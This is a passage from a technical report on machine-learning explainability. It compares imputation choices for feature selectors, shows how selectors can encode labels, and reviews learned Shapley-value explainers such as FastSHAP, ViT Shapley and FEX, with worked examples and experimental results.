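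Hidden features are easier to handle in tabular data. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) generates replacement values with a forest of decision trees. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid sampling by using TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes the training rows as part of its input. It predicts the average output given the shown features, without retraining for each subset of features. TabPFN gave the most accurate Shapley values in most of their tests. In the others, it was only marginally worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time.

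A generator also needs its own test, because high scores for the maps are weak evidence that the generator is accurate. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers of electrocardiograms and other time series by regenerating the hidden stretches. They checked whether real values fell in the generator's predicted quantiles as often as they should. The largest discrepancy was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect, and the calibration was poor on the data sets where their explanations scored best.

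### When marginal draws answer the better question

The conditional average is the right target for a selector that looks for a sufficient subset, but the wrong one for finding out which inputs a particular network uses. Suppose a second heating network ignores the temperature and outputs 0.80 in winter and 0.10 in summer. Its average prediction is 0.45 when no features are shown. Showing "freezing" raises the conditional average to 0.80, because a freezing day must be a winter day, so the temperature gets credit even though the network never uses it. Under marginal draws, the average prediction stays at 0.45.

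The first heating network has the opposite problem. Once "freezing" is shown, adding the season doesn't change the prediction under conditional draws, because "freezing" already determines the season. Under marginal draws, it raises the prediction from 0.55 to 0.90. If the training target is the network's own probability of 0.90, this raises the log-likelihood by 0.29, so a selector would show the season at any penalty below 0.29. The network does respond to the season, but part of the measured effect comes from a day that cannot occur.

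*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. It uses marginal draws by default and examines the effect of conditional draws separately.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a further objection to conditioning on observed data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, and a second records only the disturbance. The second sensor carries no information about the signal by itself, but it becomes informative once the first reading is known, so the usual methods give it credit. *cc-Shapley* uses causal knowledge to assign that credit to the first sensor. This makes sense when the scores are meant to show what is related to the target. A sufficient mask should still show both sensors, because the prediction needs both readings.

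The choice of replacement has large effects in practice. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) computed Shapley values for house prices using zeros, means, uniform draws, marginal draws and conditional draws, and the average importance of features such as floor area and building grade varied substantially. Predictive accuracy is of little help in choosing between replacements. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, in non-linear problems, the choice of imputation has limited impact on predictive performance because a flexible predictor compensates for imputation errors. The importance map may still be wrong even when the predictor compensates in this way.

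Tests that score maps by removing features also depend on what replaces those features. Menadjiev and colleagues measured how well each method's importance scores ranked parts of a time series by the effect of removing them. On synthetic series, their own method scored 0.872 and Integrated Gradients scored −0.288 when the removed parts were regenerated. With a fixed filler, the order reversed: their method scored −0.184 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.568. The reversal was milder on electrocardiograms, where their method led with 0.828 under regeneration but scored 0.374 with the fixed filler, compared with 0.517 for the best method.

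### The LEX experiments

*Explainability as statistical inference* (2023) compared imputation methods on data where at least part of the correct selection is known. It reports selection errors averaged over 100 masks drawn for each input.

The first test used three versions of the synthetic table whose eleventh feature is a control flow feature. All eleven features are independent and standard normal. Three or five of them are relevant to each row in the first two tables, and five in the third. For each table, the experiment generated five data sets, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test rows, and trained selectors that showed two to nine features. It compared three ways to replace the hidden features: zeros, zeros with a surrogate, and draws from a standard normal distribution.

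Replacing hidden features with random draws gave the best selections on the first and third tables once the number of features shown came close to the larger true count. On the second table, random draws were usually better above that count, but their results varied more between data sets. Random draws also led the selector to include the eleventh feature as soon as the number of features allowed reached the true count.

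Because the formulas are known, this test can count both missing and superfluous features. But the features are independent, so marginal and conditional imputation coincide, and the test cannot compare them or show the effect of impossible feature combinations.

The experiment then varied the constant from −10 to 9 on the third table, with five features shown. Selection and accuracy dropped sharply when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1, with or without a surrogate. *Explainability as statistical inference* concludes that the REAL-X paper's advice to use a constant outside the data is clearly suboptimal.

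That conclusion holds for these tables but not in general. On the two-panel digit images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the surrogate did best with a constant of 3 and poorly with 0, the value of a black pixel. On the faces, the constant made no difference. It is better to tune the constant on each data set, or to avoid constants.

**Two-panel images.** The second test used the images that pair a digit with an item of clothing in random order, where the digit sets the label. The selector and predictor trained together, except in the surrogate version. Near the expected selection rate of 10%, replacing hidden features with draws from the logistic mixture led to fewer selections in the clothing panel than replacing them with zeros, with or without a surrogate. Accuracy stayed high. In the reverse task, where the clothing sets the label, random draws also did better than zeros near the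 expected rate of 25%.

With a constant of −1, the selector in the surrogate versions traced the digit's shape in both panels, including the clothing panel. The visible clothing pixels then stood out against the constant in the shape of a digit. The surrogate had trained on randomly scattered pixels, never on outlines, so it probably mistook this shape for the digit itself. Masks trained with random draws varied much less between imputation methods.

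The ground truth here is an upper limit because it marks the whole digit panel as acceptable. A selector that encodes the class in the position of one pixel in that panel would make no errors, so a low error rate does not rule out encoding. A few clothing pixels can also be legitimately useful, because the predictor can use them to tell which panel is which.

The third test asked whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and counted selections outside a box around the mouth as errors. VAEAC, marginal draws and constants performed about equally in both selection and accuracy. The error count assumes that only the mouth is relevant, but cheeks and eyes also change in a smile, so a selector that shows them is counted as wrong.

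Unlike in the other two tests, the predictor was trained first and then frozen, so it could not learn a code from the selector. This may explain the tie, because if random draws help mainly by disrupting such codes, they had little to improve here. The coarse 4 × 4 pixel squares or the simplicity of the task could equally be responsible, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Whether random draws prevent encoding

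*Explainability as statistical inference* presents multiple imputation as a way to minimise encoding. Ellinson and colleagues make the stronger argument that encoding is impossible if masks are binary and the replacement values are drawn from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The completed inputs would then be indistinguishable from real ones, so the predictor could not detect which values had been replaced.

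Replacing hidden features with random draws breaks the simplest codes. If the replacement is a constant, a selector can hide a switch feature whenever it is positive, and the predictor learns to treat the constant as "positive". Ellinson and colleagues prove that when the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, such a code can omit it in at least half of the rows with no loss of accuracy. In their tests, INVASE showed the switch in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek, which uses marginal draws, showed it in nearly all rows. Hide&Seek's rate stayed above 99.4% when they raised the correlation between features to 0.9. Replacement values from knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the correlations between features, gave no further improvement.

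A small counterexample, worked out for this report rather than taken from either paper, shows that the stronger claim is false. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add a noise feature that is symmetric around zero and independent of everything else. The selector receives the whole input, so it can infer the label. It shows the noise feature only when that feature's sign matches the label, and hides everything else. The imputation method then samples the hidden features from their true conditional distribution.

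1. In half of the cases the sign matches. The selector shows the feature, and the predictor receives a sign that agrees with the label.
2. In the other half the selector hides the feature. The redrawn value has a random sign, which agrees with the label half of the time.
3. The sign that reaches the predictor therefore agrees with the label in ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of cases.

A jointly trained predictor can thus reach 75% accuracy from a feature that contains no information about the label. Replacing hidden values with a constant would have allowed 100%, because the selector could show the feature for one class and hide it for the other. Random draws reduce this leak but don't eliminate it, and it grows if the selector treats more noise features the same way. A majority vote of their signs is right 90% of the time with five such features and 97% with eleven.

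This code raises the log-likelihood more when predictions are averaged over many redraws. With one redraw per mask, the expected log-likelihood rises from −0.69 to −0.56. With very many, the predictor can base its output entirely on the sign, because its predictions average to ½ over the redrawn signs whenever the feature is hidden. The log-likelihood then approaches −0.35.

The proof by Ellinson and colleagues treats the mask as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it from the input. They acknowledge this problem for knockoffs but not for conditional draws. The example also exposes a second gap, which is that the predictor can use the code even when it cannot identify the replaced values. The completed inputs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, but the code lies in the relation between the completed input and the label.

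Their near-perfect results on switch features are compatible with this. If a selector hides a switch feature whenever it is positive, and the hidden value is redrawn, the predictor still receives the correct sign 75% of the time. But hiding the feature now reduces accuracy, so at a low penalty the selector does better to show it. The risk is greatest when an honest mask incurs a large penalty. Suppose the label depends on five features that are useless unless all are visible. With one redraw per mask, the code with a single noise feature then beats the honest mask at any penalty above 0.125 per feature, and it beats an empty mask at penalties up to 0.26.

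The remedy is to keep the predictor from learning the code. If the predictor is trained on whole inputs and then frozen, nothing in its training links the noise feature to the label. Filling the hidden features with conditional draws also avoids the impossible inputs that a constant would create. Menadjiev and colleagues combine the two by training a REAL-X-style selector and using their generator to fill in the hidden features. To check a jointly trained model for a code, one can add a column of symmetric noise to the training data and, after training, look at the rows where the selector reveals that column. If the selector is not using the column as a code, the sign of the noise should match a balanced two-class label in about half of those rows.

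## Training a network to predict Shapley values

Besides selectors, the other main kind of learned explainer predicts a score with its own definition, usually the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features. Each input therefore has a correct answer before training starts, whereas a selector's map depends on the penalty, the imputation method and sometimes an arbitrary choice between equally good features. However, computing Shapley values for enough photographs to train a network would take an enormous amount of computation. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a loss function that the Shapley values minimise, so the network can be trained without computing them first.

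### Shapley values as a weighted least squares fit

For one input and one class, let $v(S)$ be the probability that a surrogate gives the class when it receives only the features in $S$. An additive approximation gives every feature a fixed score and predicts $v(S)$ by adding the scores of the features in $S$ to $v(\varnothing)$. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the Shapley values are the best additive approximation in the following sense:

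$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq U}p(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j=v(U)-v(\varnothing),$$

with weights $p(S)\propto(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|-1)!$, known as the Shapley kernel.

To see where these weights come from, compare two features $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ both equal the same constant, which comes from the constraint. Subtracting one from the other removes that constant and every subset that contains both features, leaving

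$$c\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{i,j\}}p(S\cup\{i\})\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big],$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives a sum over the same brackets, with weights $|S|!\,(M-2-|S|)!/(M-1)!$. Since $S\cup\{i\}$ has $|S|+1$ features, the Shapley kernel is proportional to these weights. The constants agree as well, because both formulas recover the exact coefficients when $v$ is additive. All differences between scores therefore match, and the constraint fixes their overall level.

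The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. A subset drawn from it has size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(M-k))$. With 196 patches, subsets that show a single patch are drawn about 49 times as often as subsets that show exactly 98, and about 17% of draws show only one patch or hide only one.

### A three-patch example

Suppose the junco photograph has three patches, which contain the head, the tail and the branch. The table gives the surrogate's probability of "junco" for each subset of patches. Its last column adds up the Shapley values derived below.

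| Patches shown | Probability | Rise over no patches | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Tail | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Branch | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Head and tail | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Head and branch | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Tail and branch | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With three features, the kernel gives equal weight to the six subsets in the middle rows. The constraint requires the scores to add up to 0.84, so the tail and branch together must score 0.84 minus the head's score. Two rows therefore affect the head's score. "Head" pulls it towards 0.60, and "tail and branch" pulls it towards 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42. The midpoint is 0.51.

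The same calculation gives 0.24 for the tail, midway between 0.30 and 0.18, and 0.03 for the branch, midway between 0 and 0.06. The three midpoints add up to 0.78, which is 0.06 too low. The squared error rises equally fast for all three scores, so the best correction adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.53, 0.26 and 0.05.

Calculating the Shapley value from its definition gives the same answer. The head contributes 0.60 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.48 when it follows only the tail, 0.66 when it follows only the branch, and 0.42 in the two orders where it comes last. The average over all six orders is 0.53.

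The additive fit is not perfect because the patches' contributions overlap. Its mean squared error over the six subsets is 0.0046, the lowest possible for scores that add up to 0.84. An explainer's training loss therefore stays above zero even when its scores are exactly right.

Without the constraint, the best scores would be 0.558, 0.288 and 0.078, each too high by 0.028. The shift is equal for all features in any such problem because the kernel treats all features alike. The ranking is therefore still correct, and subtracting an equal share of the total excess from each score recovers the Shapley values.

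### The FastSHAP training loop

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression to masked copies, solves this least squares problem separately for every input. FastSHAP replaces the separate scores with the output $\hat\phi(x,y)$ of one network and minimises the average loss over inputs, classes and subsets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\hat\phi_j(x,y)\Big)^2\Big].$$

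Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw an input, a class and a subset $S$ from the Shapley kernel.
2. Run the explainer on the whole input to obtain $M$ scores.
3. Compute how far the scores are from adding up to $v(U)-v(\varnothing)$, and spread the difference equally over them.
4. Run the surrogate on $S$ and compare $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ with the sum of the scores in $S$.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

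A training step needs the surrogate's output for the subset, the empty input and the full input. A single subset gives a poor estimate, since drawing "head" moves the head's score towards 0.60 and drawing "tail and branch" moves it towards 0.42. But the gradients are correct on average, so with enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation, the explainer outputs exact Shapley values. Drawing each subset together with its complement makes the gradient less noisy because both effects enter the same step. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used such pairs, with 32 to 64 subsets per input.

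Step 3 projects the scores onto the set of scores with the right total, so it can only bring them closer to the Shapley values. It also helps training. On census data, the mean distance from the correct scores was 0.0229 with step 3 applied during both training and use, 0.0406 with it applied only during use, and 0.0501 without it. A perfectly trained network would do equally well in the first two cases, so the difference between them reflects how hard the loss is to optimise.

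### FastSHAP against KernelSHAP and gradient maps

The 2022 tests on tabular data used four data sets with 12 to 96 features and treated KernelSHAP's converged estimates as correct. On the census, news and bankruptcy data sets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. The best per-input alternative, which samples feature orderings in matched pairs, needed 200 to 500. These counts exclude the computation used to train FastSHAP, but the methods all estimate the same quantity.

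Jethani and colleagues could not compute exact Shapley values for images, so they tested rankings of image regions instead. They divided each image into 196 squares and explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then removed or revealed the top-ranked squares, from 0% to 100%, and measured how accurately a separate network, trained on masked images, classified 1,000 images. For a good ranking, the area under the accuracy curve should be low when the top squares are removed and high when they are revealed.

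| Method | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-10, shown | Imagenette, removed | Imagenette, shown | Minutes per 1,000 Imagenette images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
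| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.05 |

FastSHAP beat the gradient methods on every measure, although its lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette with squares removed was within the margin of error. Training, including the surrogate, took 146 minutes on Imagenette and 694 minutes on CIFAR-10. With a quarter of the Imagenette data, FastSHAP still did better than most of the other methods.

The comparison with KernelSHAP is harder to interpret. When KernelSHAP uses a surrogate, it estimates the same scores as FastSHAP up to a constant, so accurate estimates from both would have ranked the squares alike. Their results differ by up to 0.12, so at least one estimate is far from the Shapley values. KernelSHAP ran at the software's default setting, which is 2,440 masked copies for 196 features. Later work found this far too few for networks applied to images of this kind.

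The image version of FastSHAP also skips step 3. By the argument above, this doesn't affect the results of a ranking test if the fit is otherwise perfect, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. As with EVAL-X, the evaluating network's accuracy is unreliable at the two ends of each curve, because it was trained on masks that show each square with probability ½.

### Vision transformers

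In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) adapt both the surrogate and the explainer to vision transformers. They hide a patch by setting the attention paid to it close to zero in every layer, so that it doesn't influence the other patches. They then fine-tune the classifier to reproduce its original predictions from partial images, choosing the number of visible patches uniformly at random.

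Fine-tuning the classifier mattered more than how the patches were hidden. With less than a quarter of the patches hidden, most methods kept the predictions close to those for the whole image. With more hidden, the predictions stayed close only if the classifier had been fine-tuned. A fine-tuned classifier did about equally well with attention masking and with patches set to zero.

The explainer, called ViT Shapley, is itself a transformer, and it starts from a trained one because training from scratch worked less well. It uses the FastSHAP loss with the scores forced to add up correctly. Covert and colleagues also prove a bound on its error:

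$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|\le\sqrt{2H_{M-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)},\qquad H_{M-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{M-1},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. In the three-patch example, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is 0.0046. Moving 0.01 from the tail's score to the head's raises the loss by 0.000067, and the bound gives 0.014, which is exactly the distance moved.

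With 196 patches, the bound is looser, and an excess loss of 0.0001 allows a distance of up to 0.034. The bound guarantees that a lower loss brings the scores closer to the correct ones. But a practitioner who doesn't know the exact values doesn't know $\mathcal{L}^*$ either, and so can't tell from the training loss alone how accurate the explainer is.

ViT Shapley's estimates were about as close to the correct Shapley values as those KernelSHAP produced after 120,000 model evaluations. On these transformers, KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 evaluations to converge.

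Covert and colleagues also scored the rankings by deletion, where lower is better, on Imagenette and on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley scored 0.691, compared with 0.779 for the best of ten other methods and 0.951 for a random order. On MURA, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the best alternative, plain gradients. Grad-CAM, which had nearly matched FastSHAP on the ResNet, scored 0.937 on Imagenette, barely better than random.

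These tests favour ViT Shapley somewhat, because they score partly hidden images with the same fine-tuned classifier that supplied its training targets. It still led when a separately trained network scored the images. When Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images with the top patches deleted, as in ROAR, several other methods scored better than ViT Shapley. They attribute this to the shape of the deleted region, which can reveal the class. Retraining without patch positions removed the disadvantage, at least when few patches were missing.

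The explainer also outputs separate scores for each class, while most of the other methods gave similar maps whichever class they explained. In a test on classes that an image does not belong to, the correlation between the scores and the effect of removing patches was 0.67 for ViT Shapley, 0.29 for Integrated Gradients, about zero for occlusion, and close to −0.68 for the rest.

### Regression on noisy estimates

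The least squares loss applies only to the Shapley value and a few related scores. A simpler approach is to compute a rough estimate of the scores for every training input and fit the network to those estimates by ordinary regression. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can work even when the estimates are very rough.

Let $\tilde\phi$ be a noisy estimate of the scores $\phi(x)$ that is correct on average. Then

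$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\phi(x)-\tilde\phi\|^2\,\big|\,x\big]=\|\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\phi-\phi(x)\|^2\,\big|\,x\big].$$

The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the prediction with the lowest expected error is $\phi(x)$, no matter how large the noise is.

In the three-patch example, a low-compute estimate reveals the patches in one random order and records the rise from each. Depending on the order, the estimate for the head is 0.60, 0.48, 0.66 or 0.42. It never equals the exact Shapley value of 0.53, and its typical error is 0.09. But when networks are scored against these estimates, one that outputs 0.53 has an expected squared error of 0.0089, lower than the 0.0138 for one that outputs 0.60.

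If the estimates are biased by $b(x)$ on average, the best prediction is $\phi(x)+b(x)$, and more training data only brings the network closer to this wrong answer. An estimator that always reveals the head first would give 0.60 every time, and the network would learn 0.60. Consistent with this, estimates from KernelSHAP and from random orders both worked well as targets in the experiments, while SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, gave poor results. KernelSHAP is also slightly biased at small sample sizes, but evidently not enough to matter here.

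Noise in the targets can still make the explainer less accurate. For a linear explainer trained by gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the variance of the targets and is inversely proportional to the number of steps. The bound does not show that, in practice, the network can only average out noise across similar photographs, because each training photograph has a single estimate. A network flexible enough to memorise every estimate would also reproduce the noise. FastSHAP is less prone to this problem because it can draw new subsets each time it returns to a photograph.

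The main test used Imagenette and a vision transformer, with training targets computed from 512 to 3,072 KernelSHAP samples per image. The network's predictions were more accurate than the targets it was trained on, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Training the network took little computation beyond that needed to produce the targets.

In a second test, both approaches used the same total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, and the learned explainer used 2,257 because training used the rest of the computation. The learned explainer had lower error for every data set size from 250 to 10,000 images, so training it was worthwhile even for a few hundred images with no future inputs to explain. At equal computation, FastSHAP was about as accurate as regression on noisy estimates, so the main advantage of regression is that it works for any score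 with a nearly unbiased estimator.

Covert and colleagues also trained networks to predict Banzhaf values, which average a feature's contribution over all subsets with equal weight, and LIME scores. The predictions were again more accurate than the estimates used for training, but the improvement was smaller than for Shapley values because the size of the scores varied a lot from one input to the next. The researchers also trained a network to predict how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with five samples per example, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference values, compared with 0.58 for the raw estimates.

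### Scores for words

In text, the features are tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model takes as input. The model already computes an embedding for each token, a vector that reflects the token's context, and an explainer can turn each embedding into a score. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes such an explainer for classifying whether Yelp reviews are positive and for predicting whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

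Sampling can rank the tokens of the same text differently from one run to the next, and Yang found the ranking less stable for longer inputs. A trained explainer gives the same text the same scores every time. Yang's explainer learned efficiently even from 10% of the training data. When Yang removed tokens in order of importance, the explainer's ranking was more faithful to the classifier than KernelSHAP's with 200 samples, but less faithful than those of slower methods.

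Yang measured learning by rank correlation with sampled Shapley values, which are noisy. A network can be more accurate than the estimates it learns from, so its scores may be good even if the correlation is well below 1. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, because a network can make the same mistake every time.

### The 2026 time-series results

The most recent test shows how much accuracy a one-pass explainer can lose. Menadjiev and colleagues divide a signal into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and score them by Owen values, a form of the Shapley value for grouped features. They call this computation exact, although it still samples orderings of the features. It took between 2.7 and 12.6 seconds per signal, and they trained two kinds of network to replace it.

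The first is a convolutional network trained with the FastSHAP loss. It outputs a score for every time step and combines the scores within each region. Without an extra input for position in the signal, it learned only the average of its targets. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it gives matching stretches of signal the same score, even if one matters because of where it occurs. The best prediction under squared error is then the average of the correct scores. Regression on noisy estimates works for the same reason, but here the averaging removes real differences instead of noise. A convolutional network can sometimes infer position from the surrounding signal or the edges, but this one evidently did not.

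With the position input, the rank correlation between the network's scores and the effects of regenerating the regions was 0.556 on heartbeats and 0.381 on LUDB, a second set of electrocardiograms. The network failed on two synthetic data sets, with correlations of −0.18 and 0.00, while the exact computation reached 0.62 and 0.78 on the same signals.

Menadjiev and colleagues suspected a mismatch, because they had filled hidden regions with pieces of other signals during training but regenerated those regions during testing. Training on regenerated regions instead gave −0.20 and 0.01, so the mismatch was not the cause. They suggest that the classifier's response to regenerated synthetic signals is too erratic for one network to learn.

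The second network learns by regression on Owen values computed beforehand for 400 to 1,000 signals. It represents each region as a token and uses a small transformer to relate the regions to one another. Its results were much better:

| Data | Exact computation | Second network | Best of four per-input methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.114 |
| Synthetic with covariates | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
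| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.463 |

The networks did slightly worse than the exact computation on heartbeats and much worse on the synthetic data. The difference on LUDB was not statistically significant, but the test had only 20 recordings. For heartbeats, the paper's main text compares 0.556 with 0.872, but its results tables give 0.828 for the exact computation and 0.776 for the better network.

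The second network took 9 to 35 milliseconds per signal, roughly 300 times faster than the exact computation. It is slower than the first, which took 3 to 6 milliseconds, because one of its inputs is an occlusion profile that requires extra calls to the classifier, so strictly speaking it needs more than one forward pass. Since the two networks differ in their targets, inputs and architecture, the results don't show which change made the difference.

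Both networks spread any discrepancy over the regions so that the scores added up to exactly the right total. The first network's total was right even on the synthetic data, where its scores were unrelated to the regions' effects, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are correct.

### A correct score for a chosen value function

Shapley explainers avoid several of the problems of selectors. Their scores never reach the predictor, so the explainer cannot use them to encode the label. For each input, only one set of scores minimizes the loss, even when two features duplicate each other, and it gives those two equal credit. Practitioners can also measure the explainer's error directly. For the census table, which has 12 features, they can compute exact Shapley values by evaluating only 4,096 feature subsets per row. For images, they can compare the scores with those from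 a long KernelSHAP run on a small sample.

A network's accuracy only measures whether it has learned the Shapley values of the chosen value function $v$. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on marketing data with three versions of $v$, which handled hidden features with a surrogate model, values from other examples or fixed values. FastSHAP was accurate for all three, so its accuracy gave no reason to prefer one of them.

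The choice between a surrogate and values copied from random days can decide whether a feature receives any credit. For the earlier heating network that ignores temperature, a surrogate gives Shapley values of 0.175 for the season and 0.175 for the temperature on a freezing winter day, because the temperature reveals the season. Copying hidden values from random days gives 0.35 for the season and 0 for the temperature. A perfectly trained FastSHAP explainer, which uses a surrogate by default, would therefore give half the credit to a feature the network never uses.

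The scale of $v$ also affects the scores. In the three-patch example, the head's score is twice the tail's when $v$ is a probability. If $v$ is the log-probability, the scores become 1.32, 0.85 and 0.08, and the head's is 1.6 times the tail's.

An explanation depends on which features can receive credit. Menadjiev and colleagues explained a classifier that detects a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram and the patient's age and sex. When age and sex were held fixed, all the credit went to the electrocardiogram signal. When they could also receive credit, age ranked first in 62.5% of the recordings, ahead of every part of the heartbeat.

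## Training on the measured effect of removing features

A Shapley explainer learns to divide credit among features by a fixed rule. A more direct approach is to remove features, record how the target model's output changes, and train a network to predict those changes or to find the removals that cause the largest ones.

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, trained an early explainer of this kind. Their training signal for feature $i$ is the fall in the target model's error when the feature joins the others:

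$$a_i=\mathcal{L}\big(y,f(x_{\text{without }i})\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y,f(x)\big).$$

A second network learns to predict these numbers. If the error is the negative log-probability of the label, $a_i$ is an occlusion score, so CXPlain also undervalues features that duplicate each other, such as the junco's head and tail, which score 0.05 each. The training objective fits the slopes of the expected log-likelihood $F$ at the point where every feature is visible. It is therefore not a LEX likelihood, since LEX optimizes a mask distribution to make $F$ high.

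CXPlain also gives each score a confidence interval. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how it trains several networks, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training inputs, and bases the interval on the spread of their predictions. Schwab and Karlen report that this uncertainty correlated strongly with accuracy on held-out data. But the interval reflects only errors that vary with the training sample. Since all the networks are trained on the same occlusion scores, they could all predict values very close to 0.05 for both the head and the tail.

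### FEX: confidence per visible patch

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, begin with a score that covers every mask. If a masked image gets probability $f(m\odot x)$ for its class and shows $K_m$ patches, each visible patch receives an equal share of that probability. Adding up the shares over all masks gives the "empirical attribution":

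$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{m}m_i\,\frac{f(m\odot x)}{K_m}.$$

These scores are proportional to the average mask under a distribution $p(m\mid x)$ that gives each mask a probability proportional to $c(m,x)=f(m\odot x)/K_m$. FEX approximates this distribution with a selector $q$ that selects each patch independently, with its own probability, and trains $q$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}[c(m,x)]$.

Maximising this average puts all of $q$'s probability on the single mask with the highest $c$, as with the Jensen bound, so $q$ doesn't match $p$. For the junco, a mask with one patch scores 0.90 and the mask with both scores 0.95/2 = 0.475. The average mask under $p$, leaving out the empty mask because $K_m$ would be zero, gives the head and tail 0.60 each. Maximising the FEX objective instead gives one of them 1 and the other 0.

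The substitution may help. With 196 patches, nearly all masks show about half of them. A patch that raises the average probability from 0.50 to 0.51 would score about 0.502 under $p$, so an accurate approximation would produce an almost uniform map.

The same argument connects FEX to LEX. Taking the logarithm of $c$ gives

$$\log c(m,x)=\log f(m\odot x)-\log K_m,$$

which is the log-probability of the class minus a penalty that grows with the mask. The mask with the highest $c$ also has the highest $\log c$. For any single image, the FEX objective therefore has the same optimum as the penalised Jensen bound for self post-hoc training with $R(z)=\log K_z$ and $\lambda=1$. Across images the two objectives differ, because FEX averages $c$ itself and so gives little weight to images where even the best mask has a low score.

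Under this penalty, adding a second patch to the mask improves the score only if it more than doubles the probability, and adding a third only if it raises the probability by more than half. A mask with 100 patches can't score above 0.01, so a single patch that gives the class a probability of 0.02 beats it. The finished maps probably cover more than a patch or two because training is brief, one network is used for all images, and the loss has an additional term. That term makes the geometric mean of each class's scores over patches proportional to the class's predicted probability. It depends on the maps for all classes rather than on the mask drawn, so it isn't part of the LEX regulariser.

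One training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of images with the target model's predicted classes.
2. Run the explainer and draw five masks per image from the map for the predicted class.
3. Run the target model on each masked image and divide the class probability by the number of visible patches.
4. Subtract a second network's estimate of the average score for that image.
5. Make masks with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, using a policy gradient that limits how far each update can go (PPO).
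6. Train the second network on the observed scores and apply the class term.

The method needs only the target model's outputs. The image doesn't change between masks, so the five masks are independent draws and the method amounts to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. The published loss is minimised but adds the PPO term, which has to be maximised, so an implementation needs to subtract it instead.

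In the main experiment, the target model was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the explainer had the same architecture with extra output layers. One pass through 1.3 million images took about five hours on one A100 GPU. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as patches are removed from 5,000 validation images, starting with the most or the least important. It also gives the importance maps' overlap with hand-drawn object outlines, and the time and memory for 1,000 images.

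| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Overlap with object | Seconds | GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.659 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| FEX, 50,000 images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.469 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
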